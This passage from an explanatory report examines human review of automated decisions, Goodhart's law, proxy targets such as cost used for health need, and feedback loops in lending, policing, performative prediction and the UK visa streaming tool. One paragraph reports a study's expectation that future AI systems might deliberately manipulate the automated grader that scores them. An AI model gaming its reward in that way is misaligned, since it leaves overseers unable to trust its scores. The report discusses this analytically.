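**A second reviewer.** For decisions that have legal effects or greatly affect people, the checklist recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. That procedure can matter more than having a second reviewer. Suppose two officers each have a *q* of 50 per cent and an *r* of 6 per cent, so that either one working alone would leave 4 more wrong decisions per 1,000 than the software would by itself. If the software's output stands unless both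 officers want to overturn it, they correct 25 errors and spoil about 3 right decisions, a net gain of 22. If either can overturn it alone, they correct 75 errors but spoil about 105 right decisions, a net loss of 30. As with two people checking a face match, if the officers tend to make the same mistakes, the second officer helps less under the first rule and does less harm under the second.

Studies conflict on whether explaining an output helps a reviewer judge it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in their 2026 update explanations were associated with greater gains over people working alone. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants did worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive, so organisations should test them on wrong outputs as well as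 right ones.

**Logged overrides.** The checklist recommends recording and analysing every override, and auditing a sample of all decisions, for example 10 per cent. The sample matters because a log of overrides omits the errors that reviewers let through. The checklist also warns that a system needing frequent intervention is not fit for use. That is sensible if the interventions are correct, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected good advice.

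An organisation has to find out which of its reviewers' overrides were right. If it rechecks 95 overrides and finds that only 30 were right, the reviewers are making its decisions worse, and it should retrain them, give them better information or stop asking them to review that kind of case. It should also recheck overrides before using the reviewers' decisions to retrain the software, which could otherwise learn their mistakes.

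## How optimising a measure departs from its purpose

When a loan officer corrects a wrong score, the lender's target doesn't change. If that target is a poor stand-in for what the lender or the public wants, the software can do harm even when every score is accurate. Goodhart's law describes one way this happens. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the more familiar version, about measures that become targets, to Strathern.

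Goodhart's law doesn't explain why the regularity collapses, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate in the same system.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

An employer hires whoever does best on a test. Each score depends partly on merit and partly on luck, such as having slept well or having seen a similar question before. By choosing high scorers, the employer also chooses lucky ones, so its recruits will on average be worse than their scores suggest. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant think it is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

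Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection on a measure goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose a lender finds that, among borrowers with two to six earlier debts, those with fewer repaid more reliably. It starts to favour applicants with the fewest debts and ends up lending to people who have never borrowed. Some of them are careful with money, but others have just turned 18 or arrived from abroad, and the lender's records contain nobody like them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply.

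In causal Goodhart, an organisation acts on the proxy, but this doesn't advance its goal. An employment office notices that jobseekers who take a CV-writing course find work sooner, so its software sends as many people as possible on the course and cuts the benefits of anyone who refuses. But perhaps the keenest jobseekers had chosen the course and would soon have found work anyway, in which case the software raises attendance without raising employment.

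In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Job applicants learn that software ranks CVs by how closely they match the advert, so they copy the advert's wording. An applicant with the same experience who described it in her own words falls down the ranking, although nothing about her has changed. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India, in which British officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

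An AI system could also manipulate its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models trained to score well with an automated grader. It judged the models of that time too weak to manipulate the grader deliberately, but expected that later ones might, in which case its measurements might no longer hold. Developers can also distort a score by training a model on public data that happen to include the test questions, reporting results selectively, or tuning the model to please its raters. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that the score then increasingly measures this effort instead of the ability it was designed to detect. An agency that buys the benefits software with the highest test score may be buying from the developer that prepared hardest for the test.

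### A candidate who scores 4

To illustrate the regressional case, suppose a candidate's score is her true merit plus noise, where the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Because merit and noise have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average. A candidate who scores 4 therefore has an expected merit of 2, and one who scores 6 has an expected merit of 3. The gap between score and expected merit grows from 2 to 3, so it widens as the employer selects for higher scores.

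If merit and noise have different variances, *V*ₘ and *V*ₙ, the expected merit of someone who scores *s* is *s* × *V*ₘ/(*V*ₘ + *V*ₙ). When the variance of the noise is three times that of merit, a score of 4 implies an expected merit of only 1.

The employer should still prefer the candidate who scored 6, since her expected merit is 3 and the other candidate's is 2. It makes a mistake only if it takes the scores at face value, for example by paying her as though her merit were 6. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because the employer can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to discount each score. Discounting everyone by half doesn't change the ranking, but discounting matters when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a third candidate has averaged 3 over four tests. Averaging cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, so her expected merit is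 3/1.25, or 2.4. That is higher than the expected merit of the candidate with a single 4, but an employer that ranked people by score would place her lower.

This failure is mild because very large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if huge errors are much more common than huge differences in merit, a higher score among the top scorers goes with *lower* merit. For example, software might misread a date and credit an applicant with 70 years' experience. If many of the highest scores come from errors like this, raising the cut-off removes good candidates and keeps the applicants who were scored wrongly.

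A recruiter might notice the 70 years, but nothing in the file of the candidate who scored 4 would show her how much of that score was ordinary luck.

### When the target leaves something out

The employer in that example wanted only merit, but most organisations want several things and measure only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot a target that omits part of what she values, and analyses what happens as the robot continues to optimise.

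The paper illustrates its model with a system that recommends content. The system's designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the target.

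The table uses invented starting values. It assumes that the software always raises the two measured quantities equally and lowers the other two equally, and that none can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best overall | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
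| Target at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The target rises at every stage. At first the total rises too, so the software is making things better, and anyone who evaluated it then would have good reason to let it continue. By the last stage, it is giving up 2 points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points on the target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, continued optimisation eventually pushes the total below any given level, which is a stronger result than the table shows. Everything the person values must compete for limited resources, so that more of one thing eventually means less of another. The target must stay fixed, and the system must continue until it gets as close as possible to the maximum. Moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each further gain in the same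 thing is worth less. Finally, at least one omitted thing must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The table doesn't meet this last condition, because diversity and well-being stop at zero and the total therefore can't go below 14.14.

A benefits agency that rewards officials for the number of claims they decide each day has a similar structure. The officials' time is the shared resource, and time spent hearing about a funeral collection does not raise the count. The theorem applies only if the agency also meets the other assumptions, which would have to be checked, and it does not specify how soon the losses would begin.

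The result does not hold if the system cannot affect the omitted things, because every gain on the target is then a real gain. It also does not hold if people change the target often enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can secure steady improvement by repeatedly targeting whatever currently gives them the most value for the resources it uses, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Someone could also switch the system off at the best stage in the table, but she could not recognise that stage from the target, which would still be rising. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the system might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the result among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises.

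### When the organisation harms itself

The model contains one person, and only that person's values count. In practice, an organisation and the public want different things. A badly chosen target can hurt the organisation that chose it, or serve that organisation well but hurt other people.

Facebook's notifications are an example of the first. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, software scores each possible notification partly by how well it matches what the user tends to interact with, then decides whether to send it. A notification can bring somebody back to the app today, but a stream of them is annoying. The blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes company analysts who tested sending people only a few of the most relevant ones. Use of Facebook fell at first but slowly recovered over the year-long test, and by the end people who received fewer notifications were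 using Facebook more.

A company that ended the same test after a few weeks would have recorded it as a failure and gone back to sending more, as would software that adjusted itself every week to whatever had raised use. The blog gives no figure for the eventual gain, and the evidence comes from the company itself, so the example illustrates how a short-term measure can mislead better than it shows how much is lost as a result.

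Instagram, which Meta also owns, used to choose notifications by how likely people were to click on them. Someone who opens the app every hour probably clicks on many notifications and would have come back without them. Meta (2022) describes a new model that estimates what each notification adds. With this model, the company sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. The old target had a causal Goodhart problem, since clicks were correlated with visits without necessarily causing them.

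In both cases the users and the company benefited from much the same change, and the company had a commercial reason to look for it.

### When the organisation gains and the public loses

That reason disappears when other people bear the loss. A lender may earn more from a borrower who pays five late fees before clearing his debt than from one who always pays on time. Software that maximises profit will favour the first borrower, perhaps with a larger loan than he can comfortably manage. Its predictions may be exactly right, in which case an officer who compared them with the lender's records would find nothing to correct.

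In 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour posts likely to prompt comments and conversation, which it called meaningful social interactions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the company was not simply trying to raise use. But comments are a proxy for meaningful interaction, and a furious argument can produce as many of them as a friendly conversation. In internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021, Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage.

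The warnings are evidence about which posts spread, but they do not establish how much worse off anyone was or whether Facebook made more money. If angry posts do bring people back, the company gains visits while everyone, including people who have never used Facebook, lives with angrier politics. Adding a better measure to the target does not necessarily prevent this. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers already count meaningful interactions as part of engagement quality, and well-being still falls.

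### Health costs and health needs

The public can also lose when everyone involved means well. American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care for the following year, without using race, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

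The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust can keep people from getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

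To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which shows how large the disparity was. To test what a new target would achieve, they separately trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

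| What the model predicts | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, so a hospital that wanted only to control spending might prefer the model that predicted cost. Cost was an understandable choice, and the rest of the industry used it too. This was not Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because cost misrepresented Black patients' needs before anyone used it to select patients. The errors also disadvantaged Black patients in particular, unlike the noise in the hiring example, which affected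 everyone equally.

Doctors at the hospital already reviewed information from the records of patients with fairly high scores and considered whether to enrol them. Of those enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

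The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### People chase targets too

The same problem arises without software. A teacher whose school judges her by test results can drill her pupils in exam technique or alter their marks. A bank that pays its loan officers for each loan will get bad loans. Volume targets led Robodebt staff to skimp on their checks. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares choosing a target for an AI system with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which someone designs incentives for an agent whose actions she can observe only imperfectly. Putting people back in charge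 does not fix a bad target, and it also brings in the cognitive biases, fatigue and self-interest listed in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

But people seldom pursue a target as completely as software does. Caetano and colleagues point out that machines do exactly as instructed, while front-line staff routinely use common sense and discretion. An official with a target of 40 claims a day may still give ten extra minutes to the woman with the funeral money and finish the day with 39. The official's employer may count that as a missed target, but this discretion also limits how far the target can displace everything else.

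A bad target is harder to notice in time when a system optimises for it quickly. Managers might notice over a couple of years that their sales staff were drifting towards borrowers who pay late fees. Software that retrains every night could make the same shift in weeks, before anyone received a complaint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition about reaction time rules out this situation.

An administrator who confused cost with need would misjudge the patients of one hospital, whereas an automated tool can repeat the mistake wherever it is used. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools of the kind that Obermeyer and colleagues studied to about 200 million people a year. Most of these tools predicted cost, so a hospital that changed supplier would probably have bought another tool with the same flaw.

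An applicant whom one loan officer misjudges may do better with another, because loan officers make different mistakes. If every lender relies on the same score, an applicant it misjudges has nowhere else to go. But uniform mistakes are easier to find and correct. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because a single formula had scored almost 50,000 patients, and the manufacturer could remove most of it in a trial by changing one target. No hospital could change the habits of thousands of doctors that quickly. However, the manufacturer made its change only after outside researchers had obtained the data and told it what they had found.

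## How automated decisions shape the data they learn from

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the hospital software because the hospital kept records on every patient, including those the software had passed over. A lender has no repayment records for the people it refuses. Even if its model doesn't rely on a badly chosen proxy, the model learns from data that the lender's past decisions helped produce. Such decisions can hide outcomes, determine where people look for them, or change how people behave.

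### The loans nobody made

Selective observation occurs when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. For example, the lender refuses seasonal workers because its model estimates their default rate at 12 per cent, above the 10 per cent cut-off, so it never sees whether they would have repaid. If their true default rate is 8 per cent, the lender is giving up an average profit of €80 per loan without knowing it.

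The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the model estimated students' default rate at 8 per cent when it was really 12, the lender would make the loans, see the missed payments and raise its estimate. Retraining therefore corrects mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals, so most of the errors that remain hurt applicants.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes it in criminal justice as well as lending. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have returned to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants. The lender's model could pass every test on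 the lender's own records and still be wrong about seasonal workers.

Lenders can try to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, which the industry calls reject inference. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and Lessmann, 2019) introduces a version in which the model labels some refused applicants and then trains on those labels. On a real credit data set, it worked better than earlier methods. But the labels are still guesses based on people who got loans. If seasonal workers differ from those borrowers in some way the lender has never observed, the guesses can repeat the original mistake.

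A more direct remedy is to lend to some applicants whom the model would refuse. If the lender lent to 1,000 seasonal workers chosen at random, the share who failed to repay would usually fall within about two percentage points of the true rate, which is enough to tell 8 per cent from 12. If the model was right, the lender could expect to lose €80,000, and about 120 people would be left with a debt they had not repaid.

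### Patrols that find what they look for

Self-confirming allocation occurs when an organisation uses its records to decide where to look for something, then adds what it finds to those records. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but the police have 60 records from the first and 40 from the second, perhaps because they used to spend more time in the first. They have one patrol, which logs 10 incidents a day wherever it goes.

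If software always sends the patrol to the area with more records, the count is 160 to 40 after 10 days and 360 to 40 after 30. The first area's share of the records has risen from 60 to 90 per cent, although the two areas still have equal crime. An analyst who compared the software's predictions with the new records would find that the patrol had found crime every day in the area the software chose.

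A less extreme rule is to choose the area at random each day, with each area's chance proportional to its records. On the first day, the patrol has a 60 per cent chance of going to the first area, so the expected increase is 6 records there and 4 in the second. The expected count is 120 to 80 after 10 days and 240 to 160 after 30, so the expected split stays at 60 to 40 and never moves towards the true split.

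*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses this process as an urn of coloured balls. The urn would start with 60 red balls for one area and 40 black balls for the other. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back with one more of the same colour for each incident recorded.

The average split over many such urns stays at 60 to 40, but a real city is like a single urn. Early luck changes the later odds, and if crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random, with a distribution that depends on the starting counts. In this example, the first area's share would settle between 45 and 75 per cent about two times in three, and above half about three times in four.

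If the crime rates differ even slightly, the urn rule eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with the higher rate. Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding an incident in one area and an 11 per cent chance in the other. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give the second area about 52 per cent of them, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share under the urn rule approaches 100 per cent.

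But that can take a very long time. If both areas began with 100 records and grew at their expected rates, the second would have more than 200,000 records before it had twice as many as the first. When areas are this similar, the starting records and early luck would matter much more in practice, unless the software discarded old records or always chose the area with the most records.

### Correcting the patrol records

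Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the new records before the software learns from them. The more likely the patrol was to visit an area, the less likely the software should be to keep records from that area. If the patrol had a 60 per cent chance of visiting the first area, the software would have a 40 per cent chance of keeping records from there and a 60 per cent chance of keeping records from the second area.

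The expected daily increase is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.4 records for the first area and 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 for the second. Since each area gains the same number on average, the split drifts towards 50 to 50. The table compares the three rules, and the values in its last row are approximate.

| Rule | Start | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always patrol the area with more records | 60 to 40 | 160 to 40 | 360 to 40 |
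| Patrol in proportion to records (expected) | 60 to 40 | 120 to 80 | 240 to 160 |
| The same, with filtered records (expected) | 60 to 40 | 84 to 64 | 132 to 112 |

After a month, the filtered records are still skewed 54 to 46 towards the first area, so the correction is slow. It also works only if the patrols are partly random. If the police always go to the area with more records, they collect no records from the other area to keep or discard.

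The filter adjusts for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If they search people more readily in the first area, they will record more crime per visit, and the software will treat that difference as a difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues found that reports from residents, which don't depend on where officers patrol, weaken the loop but cannot remove it without the filter. These reports may also be biased if people in one area are less willing to call the police.

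Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations using data from Oakland, California, so it shows what this kind of software can do but doesn't measure how far any police force's patrols have drifted. The urn model also leaves out the possibility that patrols may deter crime, in which case sending officers somewhere would reduce the number of incidents left to record.

### People who respond to a prediction

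People also change their behaviour in response to scores. Veale, in *Shadow of the smart machine*, points to guides that tell people how to improve their credit scores. Suppose a lender's model has found that people with few credit cards repay more reliably, and a guide advises readers to close the cards they don't use. Many do so, but their finances stay the same. In the next year's data, the number of cards predicts repayment less accurately, so the retrained model relies on something else and the guide's author updates the advice.

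Some changes people make to get a better decision are real improvements. An applicant who pays off an overdue bill to raise his score may have become a safer borrower, and the lender would want the model to reward that.

An organisation's response to a prediction can also change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks he may default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling.

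A prediction can also prompt action that prevents the predicted outcome. The Actuaries Institute's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop* describes software that identifies injured workers likely to need compensation for a long time. If the insurer gives those workers extra help and they recover sooner, their records make the group look low-risk. An insurer that retrained the software on those records could withdraw the help that had sped up the workers' recovery.

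### Models that change their own data

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as coming from a fixed distribution, which describes how common each combination of characteristics and outcomes is. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. *D*(*θ*) is the distribution that results when an organisation uses a model with settings *θ*.

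The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that it helps to create:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*).

Here *Z* is one person's characteristics and outcome, ℓ is the loss (a penalty for predicting badly), and E is the average. Changing *θ* changes both the predictions and the people they apply to, which makes the best model hard to find.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data it produced. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back, but another model might have produced different data and done better on it.

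Perdomo and colleagues separate the two ideas with a coin-flip example that also works for loans. Suppose there are two equally large groups of borrowers. If predictions had no effect, one group would have a 70 per cent risk of missing a payment and the other a 30 per cent risk. But the lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, so every point it predicts above 50 per cent adds 0.2 points to the true risk, and every point below 50 subtracts 0.2.

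The lender starts by predicting that 70 per cent of the riskier group will miss a payment. The higher interest raises the true figure to 74, so the retrained model predicts 74, and the true figure rises again to 74.8. With further retraining, the prediction soon settles at 75 per cent, which matches the share of the group who miss a payment, so the model is stable and looks perfectly accurate. By symmetry, it also correctly predicts 25 per cent for the safer group.

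The optimal model predicts that about 83 per cent of the riskier group will miss a payment, but only about 77 per cent then do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions push the two groups' outcomes further apart, which makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the lender's prediction error is as low as possible, not that anyone should charge the riskier group more.

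### When retraining settles

Retraining settled in the loan example because each new model moved the data only a little. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The constant *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* is the loss's minimum curvature. A higher *γ* means that the loss rises more steeply away from the best settings, so a change in the data moves those settings less.

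Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *β*/*γ* is 4 and *ε* is 0.1, each round removes at least 60 per cent of the distance. If *ε* is 0.3, the factor is 1.2 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. Retraining might still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which it doesn't.

Suppose a school gives a year group extra tuition if software predicts that 50 per cent or fewer will graduate, and that everyone graduates with the tuition and nobody does without it. After a year with tuition, the retrained software predicts that everyone will graduate, so the school cancels the tuition. Nobody in the next year group graduates, so the software, retrained again, predicts failure and the school brings the tuition back. Any rule with a sharp cut-off can cause such jumps, because a tiny change in a prediction can completely change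 how an organisation treats someone.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran simulations with credit records in which applicants altered their details to get better scores. The records were real, but a formula determined how applicants responded, so the simulations test the mathematics and not the behaviour of actual borrowers. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of research on how people adapt to models, explains that performative prediction assumes a certain smoothness in people's responses, whereas much of the other work starts from what people are trying to gain.

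### A stable model can be a bad one

The organisation usually wants the model with the lowest performative risk, but a stable model is easier to find. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that some researchers therefore use stability as a proxy. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that otherwise retraining can settle on a model with the *highest* possible performative risk.

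Perdomo (2025) constructs such a case in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. For illustration, suppose an employment office publishes the same forecast chance of finding work for every jobseeker, and employers rely on it so heavily that it nearly comes true. The share who find work is one percentage point higher than predicted if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower if it is above 50 per cent.

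The office could choose at random between a forecast of 50 per cent and one slightly above it. About half the jobseekers would find work, so the forecasts would look accurate to anyone who compared them with the results. But the average squared error would be about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, because the forecasts don't distinguish the jobseekers who will find work from those who won't. If the office predicted zero, only 1 per cent would find work, and if it predicted 100 per cent, 99 per cent would. In either case, the error would fall to 0.01.

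Those last two forecasts have equal performative risk, though one leaves nearly everybody unemployed. Perdomo notes that a designer can choose a loss that rewards a desired outcome instead of accuracy. Somebody then has to decide which outcome to reward, because retraining doesn't determine that.

### Stability under strong feedback

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes some of the restrictions on when retraining settles by proving that a kind of stability holds however people respond. The result applies to learning methods whose average loss comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If an organisation picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with time. A single stable model can be impossible to find, or too hard to compute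 in practice.

In the school example, this could mean training on every past year instead of only the last. The forecast would soon alternate between 50 per cent and slightly more, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the same years' results. But the school would still give tuition only every other year, so half the year groups would fail because they didn't get it. Farina and Perdomo argue that their result helps to explain why common training methods avoid runaway loops. They acknowledge that stable solutions can maximise the performative risk, and leave open when stable solutions are also optimal.

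Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what a model learns from retraining when its predictions strongly influence outcomes. He assumes that outcomes also depend partly on something the model cannot change, such as the quality of a video. Suppose one video has a quality of 2 and another a quality of 1. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, so the minutes people watch equal the quality plus twice the prediction. The model starts out badly wrong, predicting 0 minutes for the better video and 10 for the worse.

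Ordinary retraining predicts 2 for the better video and 21 for the worse one, then 6 and 43, so the worse video stays ahead. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. A penalty of 3 divides each new prediction by 4, so the first round gives 0.5 and 5.25. After five rounds the predictions are about 0.97 and 0.80, and the better video is ahead. The predictions settle at 1 and 0.5, in proportion to quality. In general, if *β* now stands for the strength of the feedback and *δ* for the penalty, retraining converges when the size of *β* is less than 1 + *δ*.

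The penalised predictions greatly underestimate watching time, since people watch the better video for 4 minutes when the model predicts 1. But the platform can work out the strength of the feedback from three successive models. The better video's prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25, a ratio of one half, and multiplying this ratio by 4 gives the original strength of 2. This calculation fails if the feedback changes over time.

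The theorem also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. A lender that refuses all seasonal workers breaks that assumption, so no penalty on its predictions will show whether those workers would repay. If the stable part of watching time is how compulsive a video is, the system will learn from retraining to predict compulsiveness rather than what viewers would call quality.

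### The Home Office visa tool

The UK Home Office used a feedback loop in its visa decisions. From 2015, its "streaming tool" graded every entry visa application by a traffic-light system, according to Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020). Officers still made the decisions, but the rating played a major part in them. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted having a list of countries it considered more likely to pose a risk, but would not name them.

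Drawing on a book by Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, the Actuaries Institute explains that when the Home Office updated the ratings, it counted negative immigration decisions as breaches of visa rules, along with actual breaches. If an officer refused somebody because of a red rating, that refusal could therefore become evidence for the next red rating.

Counting refusals as breaches can quickly make two similar groups look different. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 5 per cent of those admitted from either country break the rules. The tool rates the first country red, and officers refuse 300 of its applicants, compared with 100 from the second. Of the people admitted, 35 from the first country and 45 from the second break the rules. If refusals are added to these breaches, the totals are 335 and 145, so the first country appears more than twice as risky.

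If the Home Office had counted only actual breaches among people it admitted, both countries would have had a rate of 5 per cent. This loop therefore arose because the update treated an official's suspicion as proof, which is a simpler cause than the lender's missing data. The loop closely fits the description of biased outputs influencing later inputs in Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that JCWI argued the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, the charity based its claim of irrationality on the loop, in which many refusals helped to justify keeping a nationality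 on the suspect list. JCWI also argued that the tool encouraged confirmation bias among officers.

The government said in a letter of 3 August 2020 that it would stop using the tool, and suspended it from 7 August pending a redesign. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* reports that, until the redesign was complete, officials would ignore nationality and sort applications by "person-centric attributes" such as previous travel. That removed the most obvious route for discrimination, but not necessarily the feedback loop, because someone whom an officer has wrongly refused has less previous travel to show next time.

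The Home Office gave way before the hearing, so no court decided whether the loop existed or how many people it had affected. In *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, the claimants' lawyers at Foxglove compared the alleged loop to a problem that they said researchers had documented in American predictive policing. Ensign and colleagues measured a loop precisely in a model and simulations, but the accounts of the visa tool describe one in a working system without measuring its effect.

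There is also evidence from a recommendation system in use. The Actuaries Institute describes an experiment in which the Wall Street Journal opened new TikTok accounts and watched videos chosen at random. The recommendations moved towards whatever an account had already watched, and one account ended up with highly depressive content. Because the accounts didn't reflect anyone's tastes, the experiment can't show how much the recommendations change what real people want to watch.

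The Actuaries Institute recommends measuring such effects with a control group, ideally chosen at random. The Home Office could have measured how much the ratings affected refusals by having officers decide a random sample of applications without seeing them, then comparing the refusal rate with that of officers who did. To learn whether refused applicants would have broken the rules, it would have had to admit some of them, just as the lender has to make some loans against its model's recommendation.

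## Whether human review can stop harmful optimisation

Supporters of human review might hope that it stops a system from optimising for something harmful. That hope depends on the harm showing up in individual decisions, on reviewers recognising it and refusing to go along, and on their refusals persuading whoever sets the objective to change it.

### From a refusal to a new objective

Some harms show up in a single file. An official who reads the explanation from the woman with the funeral money can see that she has little to live on. But suppose the lender's software has learned that borrowers who pay late fees are profitable, and over a year it raises their share of new loans from 10 to 20 per cent. An officer who reads 30 approvals a day sees about three such borrowers a day in January and six in December. They all meet the lender's rules, and nothing in their files shows that the software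 selected them for their late fees. To notice the change, she would have to count files over several months, which is an analyst's job. The refusals of seasonal workers are even harder to question, because the lender has no repayment data from the people it refused to show that its estimate is wrong.

An officer who sees the harm must also recognise it as harm. Reviewers often miss wrong outputs even when the right answer is known, and here she would need a standard other than her employer's. If her training tells her that a good loan is a profitable one, she will approve the late-fee borrower and see nothing wrong with it. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, argue that reviewers caught in such a conflict are as likely to follow their organisation's values as the principles of responsible AI. They rely on the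 Joint Research Centre's experiment, but the researchers who ran it mainly blamed algorithm aversion, so the evidence about loyalty to employers is weaker than Kennedy and colleagues suggest.

The officer then needs permission to refuse and must see enough files for her refusals to matter. If officers read one decision in 20 and stop half of the harmful ones they read, 97.5 per cent of the harmful decisions still take effect. Blocking one late-fee loan also does not stop the software from searching for similar borrowers tomorrow.

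Finally, someone who can change the objective has to hear about the refusals and draw the right conclusion. A manager who sees officers blocking profitable loans may decide to retrain the officers instead of changing the objective.

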